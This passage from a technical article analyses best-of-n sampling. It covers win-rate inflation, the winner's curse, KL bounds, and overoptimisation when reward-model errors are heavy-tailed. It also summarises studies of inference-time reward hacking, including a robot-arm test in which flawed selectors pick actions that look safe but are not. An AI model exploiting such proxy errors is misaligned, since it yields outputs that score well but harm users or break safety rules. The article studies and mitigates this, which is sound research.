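| Random pool member, self-matches count half | 1 − 1/(2n) | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| Random pool member, self-matches count as non-wins | 1 − 1/n | 75% | 93.8% |
| Random pool member, self-matches excluded | 1 | 100% | 100% |

With four candidates, the win rate against the pool can be anywhere from 75% to 100%, depending only on how ties are counted. Under the usual rule that a tie counts as half a win, it is 87.5%, compared with 80% against a fresh response, because a fresh response can beat the winner under the selector's own scores but another member of the pool can't.

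Average scores don't have this problem. A random member of the pool has the same expected score as a fresh response, so *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* could safely subtract the pool's average from the score of the selected response. Excluding the winner lowers the average, because only the rejected responses remain. A rejected response from a pool of four outscores 40% of the model's responses on average, compared with 50% for a fresh response.

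### When the judge measures quality

A useful evaluation compares the responses on reference quality, which the selector's score only partly predicts. A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose that, across a language model's responses to one prompt, the score and the reference quality both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. The quality of a response with score S is then

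Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) · ε,

where ε is standard normal noise. A fresh baseline has a standard normal quality of its own. The difference between the two qualities has an average of ρS and a variance of (1 − ρ²) + 1 = 2 − ρ². The winner, with the top score S, therefore beats the baseline with probability

Φ(ρS / √(2 − ρ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The win rate is the average of this expression over the possible values of S, the highest of n standard normal draws. With ρ = 0 it is 50%, and with ρ = 1 it is n/(n + 1) again. For ρ = 0.5, numerical integration gives the following results, which are original calculations rather than published measurements:

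| n | Average top score | Average quality of the winner | Win rate, selector as judge | Win rate on reference quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 80% | 65% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 94% | 74% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 98% | 81% |

With four candidates, the lead over chance falls from 30 points to 15 when the judge measures quality instead of the selector's score. If the baseline is the pool's own four members, the same model gives a win rate on reference quality of about 65% when self-matches count as half a win, 52% when they count as non-wins, and 70% when they are excluded. The half-win figure happens to be close to the win rate against a fresh response in this case.

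Under the model, perfect selection would achieve an average quality equal to the average top score, and the imperfect selector achieves ρ times that. Since random choice averages zero, recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg's results fit this well, with the two numbers within about six percentage points of each other for all six graders. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%, and GPT-5 had 0.27 and 21.0%. With four candidates, the model predicts a win rate of 58% for a correlation of 0.27 and 71% for a correlation of 0.70.

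The Gaussian model can also be used to estimate the correlation from a measured win rate. The 68% win rate of WebGPT's best-of-64 answers over single answers corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.28 between the reward model's scores and the quality that raters perceived. Inconsistency among the raters lowers this number, so the correlation with actual quality was probably higher.

The fit to Landesberg's data supports the model for pools of four, but not for much larger ones. When the correlation is positive, the model implies that quality keeps rising with n. It therefore can't produce overoptimisation, which can occur when the score's errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

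### Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's score also overstates its quality. To see by how much, write the score in the same units as quality:

score = quality + error,

with errors that average zero and are independent of quality. A correlation of 0.5 then means that the errors have three times the variance of the quality. The score of a response picked at random is right on average. The winner's score is not, because a response can come first by being good or by having a large positive error, and usually both contribute.

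In a pool of 16, the winner's score is on average 3.53 units above that of a typical response, but its quality is only 0.88 units above. In a pool of four, the corresponding numbers are 2.06 and 0.51. Going from four candidates to 16 raises the winner's score by 1.47 and its quality by 0.37, so the improvement measured in the evaluation would be four times the real one.

This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, credit it to earlier work that includes a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. They study systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test, and they measured such inflation in practice. In their Gaussian model, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by

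(1 − h²) · σ · κₙ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and κₙ is the expected highest value of n standard normal draws. For the pool of 16, this is 0.75 × 2 × 1.77, or about 2.65. The formula also suggests a correction, which is to multiply the winner's lead over the pool's average by h². An error that all candidates share raises every score equally, so it affects neither the choice nor this lead.

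The curse occurs even when all the responses are equally good. Suppose 16 responses all deserve a grade of 70, and a grader's random errors have a standard deviation of five points. The highest grade will average 70 + 1.77 × 5, or about 79. If the grader grades the winner again, the new grade will average 70, because it wasn't used to select the winner.

Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show how to remove this bias when each response already has several independent grades. With three grades per response, they select a winner using the first two and record its third grade. They repeat this with each of the other grades held out and average the three results. This gives an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses two grades. They prove that no method can do the same for a selector that uses all three if only the stored grades are available and nothing is known about the error distribution.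 Grading the winner once more makes an unbiased estimate possible for that selector.

It matters whether a selector uses two grades or three, because more grades don't always improve the choice. In one of Shah and Li's examples, two responses have true values of 0 and 0.5, and every grade is either 1 too high or 1 too low. Selecting by one grade per response gives an average true value of 0.375, but selecting by the average of two grades gives 0.344.

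Removing the bias can also make an estimate noisier. Shah and Li simulated eight equally good responses with 16 grades each, and compared their holdout method with recording the winner's average grade. The holdout method reduced the mean squared error from 0.080 to 0.045 when the selector chose from subsets of four, but raised it from 0.150 to 0.182 when the selector chose from all eight. All their experiments use simulated grades, and the method depends on the errors being independent. When repeated grades of the same response had errors with a correlation of 0.4, a bias of 0.135 remained, about a third of the standard deviation of a single grade's error. A reward model that always gives a text the same score is the extreme case, because scoring the winner again repeats the error.

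### How far selection moves the model

Researchers often plot quality against how far selection has moved the output from the model's usual behaviour, rather than against n. This puts best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. The KL divergence is the average, over the responses that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under best-of-n and its probability under the model.

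Let u be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given response. For that response to win, the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Since it can be any of the n draws, best-of-n makes the response n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n = 4, a response near the top becomes almost four times as likely, and a median response half as likely. The average of log u over winning responses is −1/n, so the divergence is

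log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The distance grows slowly with n. In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need a pool of about 60,000 responses to reach that distance.

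Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n gains almost the highest possible win rate for a given divergence. The shortfall is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. The selector's own score decides the wins here, so the result doesn't mean that best-of-n is the best way to improve actual quality.

Like n/(n + 1), the KL formula contains only n, and many papers have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that the model never produces the same response twice, and real models can. Their example is a model with just two possible responses, one good and one bad, each with probability ½. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. However large n is, selection can do no more than double the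 probability of the good response, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula grows without limit:

| n | Actual KL | KL formula | Actual win rate | n / (n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 72% | 80% |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 75% | 94% |

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) when the selector is the judge and ties count as half. The shortfall comes from ties between the winner and the baseline. Suppose the baseline and j responses in the pool share the top score. If a random draw among all j + 1 decided the comparison, the pool would win with probability j/(j + 1), but the usual rule gives it only half a win. Gui and colleagues show that the win rate is at least n/(n + 1) if ties count as wins and at most n/(n + 1) if they count as non-wins. For the two-response model with n = 4, these win rates are 97% and 47%.

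The correction hardly matters for long responses. If no response has a probability above one in a thousand, the win rate for n = 16 falls short of the formula by at most 0.75 percentage points, according to Beirami and colleagues' bound. The correction matters more for prompts with short, predictable answers. For questions such as "What is the capital of France?", they found that the KL formula gave values well above the actual divergence even when n was only about 20. Studies that used the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n had moved the model, and its real trade-off was at least as good as they reported.

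A selector that draws a new random number for each response is a further exception. It doesn't make any text more or less likely, so the actual divergence is zero, but its win rate is still n/(n + 1) if the evaluation compares responses using those same numbers.

### A whole curve from stored responses

Measuring how quality changes with n requires results for many pool sizes. Generating a separate pool for every n from 1 to 64 would take 2,080 responses per prompt. Nakano and colleagues' method of counting subsets gives results for every n up to M from a single stored set of M responses.

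With the responses in order of the selector's score, from k = 1 for the lowest to k = M for the highest, response k wins a subset of n if the other n − 1 all rank below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, and counting it as zero when b is larger than a, response k wins this share of all subsets:

weight of response k = C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n).

The weighted sum of the measured qualities avoids the randomness of drawing subsets, and it is correct on average for new pools from the same model.

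The pool of A to D shows how this works. With helpfulness as the selector's score, the order from lowest to highest is D, C, B, A. For n = 3, B wins one of the four possible subsets and A wins three, so the average helpfulness is (5 + 3 × 8)/4 = 7.25. The complete curve is:

| n | Helpfulness of the selected response | Brevity of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 0.40 |
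| 3 | 7.25 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 0.10 |

Four stored responses are enough to show that brevity falls with each increase in selection for helpfulness. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same calculation to select responses with an imperfect reward model and measure the result with a trusted one. The binomial coefficients become enormous for large pools, so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels their common factors and computes each weight as a product of small fractions.

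The estimate becomes less reliable as n approaches M. The top response has a weight of n/M, so with 64 stored responses, the best-of-64 estimate for a prompt depends on a single response. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 512 stored responses for each of 1,319 mathematics problems, which lowers that weight to one eighth for best-of-64. Averaging over many prompts also reduces the noise. But all points on the curve come from the same responses and share their errors, so the curve can be smooth but inaccurate.

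Schweisthal and colleagues also address a harder case, in which only one response per prompt has a known quality. Best-of-n makes a response n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, where u is the fraction of the model's responses that it outscores, so the average can weight each response by this factor. Researchers can estimate u by scoring more responses from the model, without measuring their quality. For n = 16, a response that outscores 95% of the others has a weight of 7.4, and a median response has a weight of 0.0005. A few prompts can therefore dominate the result, so Schweisthal and colleagues combine the weights with a model that predicts quality, and use the measured qualities to correct its predictions.

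Repeated responses require a small change to the weights. Suppose L stored responses score lower than a given response, and E score lower or the same, counting the response itself and its copies. The response and its copies together then have a weight of [C(E, n) − C(L, n)] / C(M, n). Shah and Li likewise divide the weight equally among responses with tied scores. Otherwise the winner among tied responses would depend on the order in which the software lists them.

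Ties also lower the measured rank of the selected response when tied responses share an average rank. Suppose an evaluation replaces each score with its rank divided by M + 1. Four stored responses (M = 4) then have values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and best-of-4 returns 0.8, which is n/(n + 1). If the top two scores are equal, both responses get the average of their values, so best-of-4 returns 0.7. A random tie-break would keep one of them at 0.8. Averaging before taking the maximum can lower the result but never raise it.

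The loss from ties is often negligible. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* uses 960 stored rewards per prompt, saved at such low precision that only 6% to 40% of the values in a pool are distinct, depending on the models and the prompts. For pools of at least 80, the measured win-rate curve was still at most about 0.001 below n/(n + 1). The loss would be far larger with a language model that gives most responses to a prompt the same grade, because the ties would often include the top-graded responses.

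## What happens to real quality as n grows

Adding a response to a pool can't lower the highest score in it, so the winner's average score never falls as n grows, but its average reference quality can. A new response changes the result only if it scores highest, and reference quality then changes by the difference between the new winner's quality and the old winner's. If the responses with the highest scores are worse than those just below them, a larger pool returns worse responses.

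### The curve from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as n grows, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then selected responses with a smaller model and recorded the gold model's scores for them. Because no person had to read the responses, the researchers could test very large pools.

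They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is about log n − (n − 1)/n. This curve fitted the results:

gain in gold score = d · (α − β · d),

where α and β are positive constants for a given selector. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can be very gradual. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 when n is about 150, is still 0.95 at n = 1,000, and falls to zero when n is about 24 million.

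The curve summarises measurements without explaining them. It also has a peak for every positive β, but with some selectors real quality may never peak. Later work therefore studies the selector's errors instead.

### Quality among the highest-scoring responses

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe a selector by a function Q(u), the average quality of the responses that outscore a share u of the model's output. Q(0.5) is the quality of responses with a median score, and Q(0.99) that of responses at the edge of the top 1%. Best-of-n makes a response n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, so the winner's average quality is

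V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% almost half the time. A selector can therefore do well on typical pairs of responses and still choose badly from a large pool.

The gain from one more response is

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ · (1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that all n existing responses rank below u and the new one ranks above it. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding another response depends mostly on whether quality is still rising around the top 1/n of scores.

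Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't change direction more often than Q does. If quality never falls as the score rises, increasing n never lowers V(n). If quality rises with the score and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak, so a developer who could measure V(n) exactly could stop increasing n at the first decline without missing a higher value later.

Response quality at small n is a poor guide to quality at large n. Suppose the only bad responses are those with the top 0.1% of scores. The selected response is then bad 1.6% of the time at n = 16 and 63% of the time at n = 1,000.

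### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Whether Q falls near the top depends on how often the selector makes very large errors. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. The score is quality plus an error that is independent of quality. A response with a score of s is then either a right one with an error of s − 1 or a wrong one with an error of s. The odds that it is right are

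p(s − 1) / p(s),

where p is the probability density of the errors.

In the light-tailed case, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The odds that a response with score s is right are then e^(s − ½), which is about 12 at a score of 3 and 90 at a score of 5. An error of 5 is about 90 times rarer than an error of 4, so a response that scores 5 is almost certainly right.

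In the heavy-tailed case, the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often. The odds are

((3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²))².

They peak at about 3.1 and then decline, reaching 1.5 at a score of 10. An error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9, so a score of 10 provides little information about quality.

The Laplace distribution lies between these cases, because the odds stay constant at high scores. With a scale of 1, they stay at 2.7 for every score above 1. The table shows the probability that a response with a given score is right:

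| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |

With normal errors, about one response in 80 scores above 3, and the selected response keeps improving as the pool grows. With Student's t errors, best-of-10 returns a correct response about 72% of the time, but best-of-800 only about 59%. As n grows further, accuracy falls back to 50%, the same as choosing at random.

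Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the average quality of the selected response approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off above the average without selection with Laplace errors, and returns to that average with heavy-tailed errors.

In their simulations with pools of up to 512, quality eventually fell for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, however strongly score and quality were correlated. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512. It must eventually fall there too, but only in pools far larger than anyone would draw.

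### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Normal errors guarantee improvement only if they have the same spread for good and bad responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, drop that condition. They treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, the highest of many is roughly

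μ_c + σ_c · √(2 log n),

and the same formula with μ_w and σ_w applies to wrong answers. In small pools the means matter most. In large ones the square root keeps growing, so the answers with the larger spread win:

| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
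| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

In the second row, where overoptimisation occurs, setting the two maxima equal gives an approximate turning point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point is a pool size of about 7. With 1.3 it is about 260, and with 1.25 it is about 3,000. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations can change the recommended pool size more than tenfold.

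This is worse than with heavy tails, because accuracy falls below that of random choice. Gui and colleagues also found this in a simulation with continuous quality. In one of their simulations where quality declined in large pools, the selector still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

### How often real selectors fail

The evidence on real reward models depends on how many answers were sampled per problem. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no accuracy curve showed a statistically clear decline. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, was given only the answers to MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256. The decline almost disappeared when the researchers restored the usual chat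 format with a placeholder for the question, so the wrong format may have caused much of it.

They also used the pools of 32 responses from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, with 13 reward models on five tests. In six of the 65 combinations of model and test, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. On that test, one reward model did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 points by n = 32. For three others, picking a response at random would have been better than any best-of-n selection, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than random choice.

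Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score much larger pools, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the pattern that leads to overoptimisation. This is consistent with failures being rare at n = 32, since quality may not start to fall until n is well above 32.

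### The dispute over best-of-n as a rule

Even if best-of-n can fail, another rule might not do any better with the same reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, conclude that a better rule exists. A year later, in a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block concluded that no rule can do much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Block is an author of both papers, and the two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions:

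| Assumption | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the same model |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared difference from the true reward | Rate of disagreement with the true order of pairs |
| Distance between the model and the comparator | χ² divergence | E_M divergence |

Both papers calculate regret, which is how far the selector falls short of a better model that a developer would like to match. This better model is called the comparator. The last row describes how much more likely the comparator makes some responses than the original model does. E_M counts only the excess over a factor of M, so it is zero if the comparator makes no response more than M times as likely as the original model does.

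Writing ε for the pairwise error rate, Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-n is at most

n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M, with M = n / log(1/ε).

The first term is the regret from overoptimisation. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so it can also return responses that the reward model misjudges up to n times as often. The second term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain the comparator's good responses. The best n balances the two terms. The paper proves that every rule has regret of about this size in the worst case, apart from the logarithm.

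Most of the disagreement comes from using different measures of success. Suppose a selector returns a disastrous response on 1% of prompts. Its win rate falls by at most one point, however bad those responses are, but its average reward falls in proportion to the damage. The proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relies on rare responses like these, which greatly affect average reward. Average reward is the better measure for a system that gives medical advice, because the win rate doesn't reflect how bad rare failures are. If every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues also find best-of-n optimal with a well-chosen n.

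"Optimal" here means only that no rule can guarantee much more than best-of-n in the worst case. The theorem doesn't show that best-of-n works well with a real reward model. With a pairwise error rate of 1% and n = 64, the first term is already 0.64 before the logarithm, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1. Real reward models often disagree with people on far more than 1% of pairs. A developer also has to choose n without knowing ε or the comparator.

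The guarantee becomes weaker when the baseline is another model, as in AlpacaEval. Sriraman and Block then assume that no response is more than L times as likely under the baseline as under the model that generates the pool, and the overoptimisation term grows by a factor of L. L can be very large for long responses. If the baseline gives each of 200 tokens a 10% higher probability than the other model does, the whole response is about 190 million times as likely under the baseline. Sriraman and Block criticise earlier work for making a similar assumption when modern responses are so long, but the same objection applies to their own result.

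### Choosing n from data

Developers can limit overoptimisation in several ways, and each has a cost:

| Method | Response returned | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned n | The highest score among n, with n chosen on test data | Quality labels |
| Soft best-of-n | Response i with probability proportional to e^(rᵢ/T) | A temperature T |
| Caution | The highest value of r − λ · a, where a measures how unusual the response is | A second network and a weight λ |
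| Top-quantile selection | A random pick from the top n/M responses | A value for M and a larger pool |

The most direct remedy is to measure quality at several pool sizes and use the best one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method that uses validation data to find the n at which true reward peaks, which is where V(n) stops rising. For soft best-of-n, it can find the best temperature in the same way.

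Gui and colleagues tested a simple version on the pools of 32. On half of the prompts, they checked whether the four highest-scoring responses were worse than average. If so, they chose the n that worked best on those prompts and applied it to the other half. Compared with always using best-of-32, this gained 0.85 percentage points on average over the 65 combinations, and 9.2 points in the six where the top-scoring responses were poor. The method requires quality labels for every combination of task, language model and reward model. Ordinary accuracy on pairs predicted almost as well where a smaller n would help, so a developer who already has that figure can use it to spot likely cases.

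Yano and colleagues avoid labels by fitting two normal distributions to the scores in the pool as it grows. They assume that the distribution with the higher mean describes the right answers, and they estimate n* on that basis. If the other distribution has the larger spread and the pool has already passed n*, they stop drawing responses, but never before they have 32. With one reward model that was often prone to overoptimisation, this raised accuracy and saved responses on datasets where large pools did harm. It didn't improve accuracy on the other datasets. The rule takes little compute, but it relies on an assumption that can't be checked from the scores alone, and its estimate of n* is very sensitive to the spreads.

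### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, the random draw that favours higher scores, becomes ordinary best-of-n at a temperature near zero and random choice at a very high one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows, the probability of returning a response y approaches

P(y) · e^(r(y)/T) / (average of e^(r/T) over the model's responses),

where P(y) is its probability under the original model. A larger pool then no longer makes selection more extreme without limit, as it does in ordinary best-of-n. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the limit and the actual distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2T)) / n. This is 1.4/n at T = 0.5 but about 5,500/n at T = 0.1, so sharper selection may need a far larger pool to come close to the limit.

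Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study what happens when the reward model makes mistakes. They measure its error by

(1/β) · log E[e^(β · error²)], with β = 1/T,

where E is the average over the model's responses. As β approaches zero, this becomes the average squared error, and as β grows it approaches the largest squared error on any response. A single badly overrated response can therefore matter much more under sharp selection. They report that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

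However, the limit above assumes a finite set of responses, and a fixed temperature doesn't protect against heavy-tailed scores. When scores are heavy-tailed, the gap between the two highest tends to grow with the pool, so soft best-of-n returns the top response more and more often and ends up behaving like ordinary best-of-n. Using ranks instead of scores avoids this. Gui and colleagues tested a rank-based version, which gained 0.7 points on average over best-of-32, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and 9.2 points in the six bad cases. That is about as much as they gained by limiting n.

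### A test on robot control

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short action sequences from camera images and instructions. The selector was a physics simulator that predicted the next five control steps and weighted safety and progress equally. The researchers made three flawed versions of this simulator. The predicted arm responded too weakly to commands in one and too strongly in another, and the third had noisy predictions of object positions. They then ran the chosen actions in an accurate simulator, on 60 tasks with ten runs each.

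On average, selection helped even with a faulty simulator. The share of runs that completed the task without breaking a safety rule rose from 43.8% with one proposal to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% with an accurate selector. But larger pools did harm in some groups of tasks. With the simulator that overestimated the arm's response, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, so the declines don't show how common such reversals are.

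Because of the errors, the selector also chose more actions that looked safe but weren't as the pool grew. In 40 of the tasks, with noisy object positions, the researchers considered only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that led to a violation still rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Filtering by the selector's own safety prediction can't remove these actions, because they have already passed that filter.

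Soft selection was a modest improvement. The table compares ordinary best-of-75 with the temperature that achieved the highest rate of safe completion for each error:

| Simulator error | Safe completion, ordinary | Safe completion, soft | Violations, ordinary | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Response too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
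| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

No single temperature was best for every error and both measures. The researchers tried four temperatures and reported results on the same tasks, so the best ones probably look slightly better than they are. With 600 runs per setting, differences of four points could also be partly due to chance.

Soft selection with a faulty simulator reached 53.0%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary selection with an accurate one. If that difference is real, protection from simulator errors can't fully explain soft selection's advantage. Even the accurate simulator looked only five steps ahead, so its scores predicted task completion imperfectly, and always choosing the top score may have been too strict.

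The researchers also fitted new safety and progress weights for each type of error and used them in soft selection, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. With the simulator that underestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. With noisy positions, the fitted safety weight was zero, and violations rose slightly.

### Penalties for unusual responses

Reward models are more likely to misjudge responses unlike those in their training data, and a large pool contains more of these. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for being unusual:

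adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

Here T(x, y) is the reward model's internal representation of the prompt and response at one layer, and P(x, y) is a second network's prediction of it. The researchers train the second network only on ordinary responses from the language model, so its predictions tend to be worse on unusual ones. The training needs no quality labels. After training, computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the reward.

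They tested this "caution" method with responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an older reward model, OASST. The second network was trained on responses to GSM8K problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
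| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution added 9.6 points at n = 512, where overoptimisation was most severe, and 3.3 points at the peak. Yu and colleagues' table shows accuracy falling 1.5 points from the peak, although they write that it rose steadily with n. The method wasn't very sensitive to the penalty's weight. With both quantities on a common scale, final accuracy was 80.2% when the penalty had 60% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%.

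The penalty alone did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests, so most of the improvement came from choosing typical responses and relying less on the reward model. Choosing typical responses works when they are often right, but it could do harm when the best answer is unusual, for instance in creative writing, which the researchers didn't test. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In their example, the penalty rejected a wrong response that ignored the required answer format and favoured a correct one that followed it.

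A more accurate second network gave worse results, probably because it also predicted unusual responses well and so penalised them less. The choice of target also affected accuracy, which never exceeded 74.9% at n = 512 when the researchers replaced the reward model's representation with the output of a random network.

### Regularised selection

Regularised selection limits how far the selected responses can depart from the model's usual output. Huang and colleagues use a penalty based on the χ² divergence and prove that this prevents quality from falling as n grows. In experiments, however, the method rarely beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, according to both of Block's later papers. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the method's regret in win rate is many times that of their own alternative.

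Their alternative replaces the χ² penalty with one based on E_M. The solution turns out to be very simple: draw n responses, keep the top n/M by score and return one of them at random. With n = 64 and M = 16, the selector picks one of the top four. It never makes a response much more than M times as likely, however large the pool. The regret, again up to a constant factor, is at most

E_M + M · ε + 1/n,

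so drawing more responses no longer worsens the guarantee. In the example with Student's t errors, picking at random from the top tenth returns a right response about 73% of the time in any large pool, whereas the accuracy of best-of-n falls towards 50%.

When the baseline is another model, the last term becomes √(M/n). With M = 16, reducing it to 0.01 would take 160,000 responses instead of 100. The term is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when quality doesn't need to keep rising with n. The method still requires a good value for M, and a developer who has one could get a similar result with much less computation by drawing about M responses.

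## Judging with the scorer that made the selection, or one like it

If one scorer both selects and judges, the win rate is n/(n + 1) whatever the quality of the responses. Evaluators who know this use a different scorer as the judge, which solves the problem only if the two scorers make different mistakes. If both overrate the same responses, best-of-n will tend to pick them and the judge will count them as improvements.

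The Gaussian model of scores and quality shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the selector and the judge each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and the selector picks from 16 responses. The selected response is then better than a fresh one 74% of the time. The win rate that the judge reports depends on how strongly the two scorers' errors are correlated (these are original calculations):

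| Correlation between errors | Correlation between scores | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 74% |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 85% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 94% |

If the judge's errors are independent of the selection scorer's, the measured gain is too small, because the judge's noise turns some wins into losses. Errors the two share raise the measured gain, and in the second row this increase happens to cancel the effect of the noise exactly.

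### Metric bias in translation

The clearest measurements come from machine translation, where researchers have many automatic metrics and can check them against human ratings. Quality-estimation metrics need only the source text and the translation, so selecting with one is plain best-of-n. Other metrics compare the translation with a human-written reference, which isn't available when a system translates a new text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection instead uses the candidates themselves as references and returns the one with the highest average score against the pool.

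Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs. They selected from these pools with 17 metrics in turn and scored the results with the other metrics as well. The baseline was a greedy translation, for which the model always takes the most probable next token. The table shows part of their results, with the metric used for selection in the rows and the metric used for evaluation in the columns:

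| Selected with | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
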